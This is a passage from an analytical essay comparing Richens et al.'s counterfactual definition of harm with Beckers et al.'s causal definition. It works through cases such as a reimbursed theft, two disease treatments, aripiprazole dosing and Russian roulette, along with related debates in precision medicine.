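In another counterexample, Bob has 1 dollar. Alice hacks into his credit card and steals K dollars, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him K dollars. If T is the amount stolen and G the gift, then

$$G=T,\qquad O=1-T+G,$$

and Bob ends up with 1 dollar whatever K is. Let his utility be the money he has. With the default at his original dollar, H1 fails because 1 is not less than 1, so Alice did not harm him.

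H2 does hold. If we keep Eve's gift fixed at K and remove the theft, Bob has 1 + K dollars. The amount of harm is therefore max{0, min(d, 1 + K) − 1}, which equals K only if the default d is at least 1 + K. For a theft of 50 dollars, Bob's default would have to be at least 51 dollars, though he never had more than one dollar of his own. Richens and colleagues point out that the default should not depend on how much Alice steals. Their own definition gives a harm of K, but only if the analyst uses path-specific harm and blocks the path through Eve's gift. If no path is blocked, the harm is 0 here too.

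Beckers and colleagues reply that calling a theft harmful even if someone reimburses the victim makes sense only if "harm" means something close to blame. This is more persuasive than their reply about the golf clubs. Bob is no worse off once he is reimbursed, and we can condemn Alice for stealing without saying that he is worse off.

But *Quantifying Harm* also implies that Eve, in the same example, did not benefit Bob, although without her he would have been K dollars poorer. It defines benefit as the mirror image of harm, with its own default, which may be higher than the default for harm. At a child's birthday party, for instance, a present worth less than 15 dollars might be a harm, one worth more than 20 a benefit, and anything in between neither. An act can then be a benefit only if the person ends up above the upper default, and Eve's money just brings Bob back to 1 dollar. An appeal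 to blame does not explain why Eve's gift is not a benefit. Under RBT, she benefits him by K dollars if her default is to give nothing.

A different outcome variable works better here than it did for the golf clubs. If we measure Bob's money just after the theft and before the gift, his utility is 1 − K, the default can stay at 1, and the harm is 1 − (1 − K) = K. But somebody has to decide when to measure. A surgeon's patient, for example, is worse off just after the first incision and better off a month later. We could instead count the theft itself as a loss to Bob, even after he has the money back. The harm would then be the size of that loss, which need not be K, and we would have to believe that a theft Bob never noticed made his life worse. A context-dependent default could also produce the right number, since the context determines how much Alice steals, but the default would have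 to rise with every dollar she took.

### What the modeller has to supply

The list of available actions can matter as much as the default. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin in which Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river and accidentally breaks her arm. If the model's only options are this rescue and no rescue, Veronica did not harm Betty, because Betty would otherwise have drowned. If the model also includes a rescue that leaves the arm intact, then under BCH Veronica harmed Betty if the default is being safe and uninjured, but not if the default is drowning. Under RBT, adding that rescue changes nothing unless the modeller also makes it the default action.

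Before either definition gives a verdict, then, the modeller has to supply the following:

| | RBT | BCH |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | A causal model, with probabilities for whatever nobody observed | A causal model and a context |
| What matters to the person | A utility function, which may depend on the action as well as the outcome | One outcome variable, and a utility for each of its values |
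| Alternatives | One default action, policy or event | Every alternative that the model should allow |
| Threshold | None | A default utility, or a lower and an upper one if benefit also matters |
| Causal routes | All of them, or a choice of which to block | No choice of routes, but the variables in the model determine the possible contingencies |

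## How much harm is done, and how should that guide a decision?

When every available action might harm someone, we need to know how much harm each is likely to do. Richens and colleagues introduce this problem with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%. The recovery rate is 80% for both, so an algorithm that looks only at recovery rates would rate them equally.

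Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. They cite no study of doctors, but Beckers and colleagues accept the claim. Both groups agree that treatment 1 does less harm, but they disagree about the amounts.

### Counting the deaths

In RBT's model, three independent traits determine what happens to a patient. Half of patients are robust, meaning they would recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies if he is resistant and not robust, with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A patient on treatment 2 dies if he is allergic, also with probability 0.2.

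Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default action be no treatment. The expected harm under RBT is then the probability that a patient dies on the treatment but would have lived without it. For treatment 1 this is 0, because nobody who dies on it is robust. For treatment 2 it is the probability that a patient is both allergic and robust, which is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

Under BCH, as in the golf club case, the harm is how far the actual utility falls short of the default or of the best alternative outcome, whichever is lower. (The formula in RBT's appendix has a misplaced bracket, which doesn't affect the result here because death has utility 0.) Beckers and colleagues set the default utility d to that of being cured, which is 1, so the expected harm is the probability that the treatment causes death. They get 0.16 for treatment 1 and 0.20 for treatment 2.

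Neither group breaks down the difference between their results, but we can do so from the model by changing one part of the comparison at a time:

| Comparison | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With no treatment only (RBT) | 0 | 0.10 |
| With no treatment and the other treatment | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| The same, with contingencies allowed (BCH) | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Once each treatment is an alternative to the other, the harms are equal. BCH therefore ranks treatment 1 as less harmful only because of preemption. The last row differs from the one above it because of the 4% of patients who are resistant, allergic and not robust, and who die whatever the doctor does. On treatment 2, the allergy kills them before the disease can, so the treatment is an actual cause of death. On treatment 1, the disease kills them, and Beckers and colleagues say no event we could hold fixed would save them.

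That last claim depends on a causal model, which they do not give. Suppose treatment 2 clears the disease in everyone, but allergic patients die of a separate reaction, and the model includes a variable for that reaction. An allergic patient who dies on treatment 1 does not have the reaction. If we hold that fact fixed and switch him to treatment 2, he lives. By BCH's definition, treatment 1 caused his death, so its expected harm rises to 0.20 and the two treatments tie. As with the drowning soldier, the harm depends on a contingency that could never have happened, because this patient would always react to treatment 2. A modeller can avoid the tie by assuming that treatment 2 doesn't clear the disease in allergic patients, but it is odd for the ranking to depend on that assumption.

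### Which alternatives should count?

Richens and colleagues object that BCH measures harm against the best possible option for each patient. No patient does worse on treatment 1 than without treatment, yet BCH gives it a harm of 0.16. They say that medicine usually measures a drug's harms against a placebo or a control group. If some patients would do better on another drug, doctors call the first drug less effective for them, not harmful. They accept that BCH's measure might suit a doctor who could foresee which treatment would work for each patient.

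Under BCH, the harm of a drug also depends on which other drugs are available. Suppose a third drug saves half of all patients, independently of the other three traits. It would save some of the patients who die on both existing treatments, so the harm of treatment 1 rises from 0.16 to 0.2 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.18, even though treatment 1 works exactly as it did before.

Beckers and colleagues make the opposite complaint about RBT. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm, which they say would make not treating preferable to treatment 2. Their own definition avoids this by assigning a harm of at least 0.46 to treating nobody, since half of untreated patients die and 92% of those would have survived on at least one of the treatments.

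However, Richens and colleagues do not recommend simply minimising harm. They recommend maximising a harm-penalised utility,

$$V=U-\lambda h,$$

where U is the ordinary utility, h is the harm and λ is the decision-maker's aversion to harm. When λ is 0, this is ordinary expected utility. In general, the decision-maker will accept one more unit of harm only for more than 1 + λ units of benefit.

The expected value of V is 0.5 for no treatment, 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2. Treatment 2 is worse than no treatment only if λ is greater than 3, and treatment 1 is the best option whenever λ is positive. This answers the objection if λ is small. But Richens and colleagues use λ values of 10 and 100 in their drug example, because they think medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm. If treatment 2 were the only treatment, a doctor with λ = 10 would give it a value of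 −0.2 and treat nobody. Out of every 100 patients, 50 would die instead of 20. The doctor could use a smaller λ for a deadly disease, but RBT has no rule for choosing it.

### What RBT's simpler comparison makes possible

Comparing every action with one default, using only but-for causation, allows Richens and colleagues to prove results that they say actual causation would rule out. Their Theorem 1 is

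$$\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \bar a,x]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a,x],$$

where b is the benefit. In words, the expected gain in utility from an action, relative to the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Treatment 1 saves 30% of patients and harms none. Treatment 2 saves 40% and harms 10%. Both therefore improve on no treatment by 0.3, and anyone who maximises expected utility will be indifferent between them.

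Theorem 4 shows that giving an algorithm a better objective, such as one that penalises deaths on treatment 2, will not always solve this problem. The theorem covers any objective that depends only on the action, the background facts and the actual outcome, which Richens and colleagues call a factual objective. It requires a default and two other actions whose possible utilities overlap, so that none of the three is certain to turn out better than another. Under these conditions, for any factual objective, the outcomes could change so that maximising it leads to needless harm, meaning that another action would have had at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm.

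The proof relies on the fact that the same statistics can be consistent with very different amounts of harm. Suppose drugs A and B both have an 80% recovery rate and half of untreated patients recover. In one world, everyone who dies on drug A would have died without treatment, so its harm is 0. In another, everyone who dies on it would have lived without treatment, so its harm is 0.2. Drug B's harm is 0.1 in both worlds. The recovery rates are also the same in both, so a factual objective must rank the drugs the same way in each. If it favours A, it picks the more harmful drug in the second world, and if it favours B, it does so in the first. If it is indifferent, it permits the more harmful choice in both.

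This is a strong result, although it shows only that such a change is possible, not that it is likely. It also creates a difficulty for RBT. If we can't determine from a trial which world we are in, we can't determine how harmful drug A is either, because calculating the harm requires the causal model. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound, because the probability of harm cannot exceed either the chance of surviving untreated or the chance of dying on the treatment. For both of the original treatments this bound is 0.2. A cautious algorithm using this bound could not distinguish between the treatments, and if λ were above 1.5 it would withhold even treatment 1, which is harmless.

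Richens, Beard and Thompson use the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole as a worked example. They take a model of how symptoms respond to dose from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, let utility be the improvement in symptoms, and use a dose of zero as the default. Expected improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. They find that a lower dose can reduce the expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment effect by only 2%.

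However, the expected harm at 19.3 mg was already tiny. Calculated from the reported parameters, it is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an expected improvement of about 10.4 points. This is why λ has to be so large to change the dose much. The calculation also leaves out side effects, which are probably what most patients worry about, and assumes that the unexplained part of a patient's response would be the same at either dose. The trials cannot check this assumption because no patient takes two doses at once. The example shows that the method can be used with a realistic model, but it is weak evidence that doctors are giving harmful doses.

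### Computing harm and adding it up

BCH is harder to compute. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an act harmed someone is DP-complete in general, so it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly (the class NP). It requires finding an alternative and a contingency that together lead to a better outcome, and showing that no smaller part of the act would count as the cause. Computing the amount of harm is also intractable unless P = NP.

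Richens and colleagues think this rules out BCH for most machine learning, and give their aripiprazole model as an example because its doses and outcomes are continuous. Beckers and colleagues reply that many real models have few variables, and that larger ones, such as models of government policy, are probably symmetric enough to be manageable. They add that but-for causation is often sufficient and is much easier to compute. They only suspect that larger models are symmetric enough, but aripiprazole is a poor example of the problem. Its model has no variables between dose and outcome to hold fixed, and rounding doses to the nearest milligram would make the calculation easy. A model of years of care, with dozens of tests and treatments, would be a more serious problem for BCH.

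To measure the harm that a policy does to many people, RBT takes an average or a sum. Beckers and colleagues think this is often too simple, and suggest several refinements:

- **Weighting probabilities.** Driving at 80% of the speed limit halves the risk of a fatal accident, from one in a million to one in two million per trip, but most people still prefer to drive at the limit. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce this preference by treating such small risks as zero. This describes how people behave, but it does not show that a manufacturer of driverless cars should ignore the deaths.
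- **Protecting groups.** A policy receives a penalty if the average harm to some group, chosen in advance, exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. The group can be a single person.
- **Separating harm from benefit.** Each can have its own threshold, as with the birthday presents, so a policy may leave some people neither harmed nor benefited.

They also argue that a good choice of default utility can prevent a hospital from killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, to save five patients who need transplants. They say that if the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. But if the hospital leaves Billy alone, the five patients die, which is worse than that default, and his organs would have saved them. By BCH's own definition, the hospital therefore harms all five unless their default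 is death. Under RBT's definition, leaving Billy alone causes no harm if that is the default action. However, if each life is worth 1, RBT's harm-penalised utility still favours killing him unless λ is at least 4.

### The debate in precision medicine

Statisticians have had a similar dispute about precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the individual patient. Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized decision making*, argue that we can make better decisions by combining trials with observational data to learn about individuals. Beckers and colleagues summarise their position as a rule to treat a patient if

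$$P(\text{benefit})>(1+\lambda)\,P(\text{harm}),$$

where benefit means that the treatment saves a patient who would otherwise die, and harm means that it kills one who would otherwise live. They claim that RBT generalises this rule. This is correct, since Theorem 1 turns the harm-penalised utility into the same inequality when the default is no treatment. For treatment 2 the inequality is 0.4 > 0.1(1 + λ), which again holds only if λ is below 3. Beckers and colleagues add that their objections to RBT apply to Mueller and Pearl too. The objections to but-for causation and to the default do carry over, but the complaint about ignoring other treatments does not apply when there is only one treatment to consider.

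In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call this approach "dangerously misguided". They defend the standard rule (λ = 0) of treating whenever the average effect is positive. Any rule that departs from it leaves fewer patients alive on average.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, argue that medical ethics concerns whether a doctor took due care, given what she could know. On their "interventionist" definition, a treatment is harmful if patients with the same relevant features would do better on average without it. If the doctor knows nothing about a patient, treatment 2 is harmless, because it raises his chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.8. If a test shows that he is allergic, the treatment is harmful, because it lowers that chance from 0.5 to 0. This definition needs no unobservable facts, but under it,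 a doctor without the test has no reason to prefer treatment 1.

Observational data can sometimes narrow the range of possible harms. Suppose 80% of patients recover in a trial of treatment 2, but 88% recover in ordinary practice, where doctors choose between treatment 2 and no treatment. If the patients are otherwise alike, at least 8% must be people who recovered without the drug and would have died on it. Sarvet and Stensrud explain this reasoning but think the same data can be used without counterfactuals. The doctors evidently knew something about their patients, so the treatment they intended to give is a relevant feature of each patient. Their later reply to Mueller and Pearl, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), argues that the two approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. The choice between treatments 1 and 2 is presumably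 not such a setting, since only the counterfactual approach distinguishes them.

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) challenges RBT more directly. A player has a gun that will kill him with probability 1/6 and can switch to one that will kill him with probability 1/7. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, switching saves him with probability 6/42 and kills him with probability 5/42. Gelman and Mikhaeil count a loss twice as heavily as a gain, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1 in RBT with the current gun as the default. With this weighting, or with any λ above 0.2, the player should keep the deadlier gun.

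They suggest comparing the chances of survival before applying the extra weight, at least when the randomness comes from the treatment and not from differences between patients. The weighting would still apply to treatment 2, where an allergy determines who dies. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that this remedy is ambiguous and unnecessary. They prove that utilities like RBT's satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided that a person's preferences can cover what would have happened as well as what did. They also apply the roulette numbers to a bail decision, where a judge may reasonably care more about avoiding the harms of unnecessary bail than about preventing new arrests. This answers the charge that RBT is incoherent, but it is still bad to prefer the deadlier gun.

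The preference disappears if the default action is not playing, because each gun's harm is then its chance of killing the player. BCH gives the sensible answer without a default action. If the default utility is that of survival and each gun is compared with the other, the harm is 5/42 for the safer gun and 6/42 for the deadlier one.
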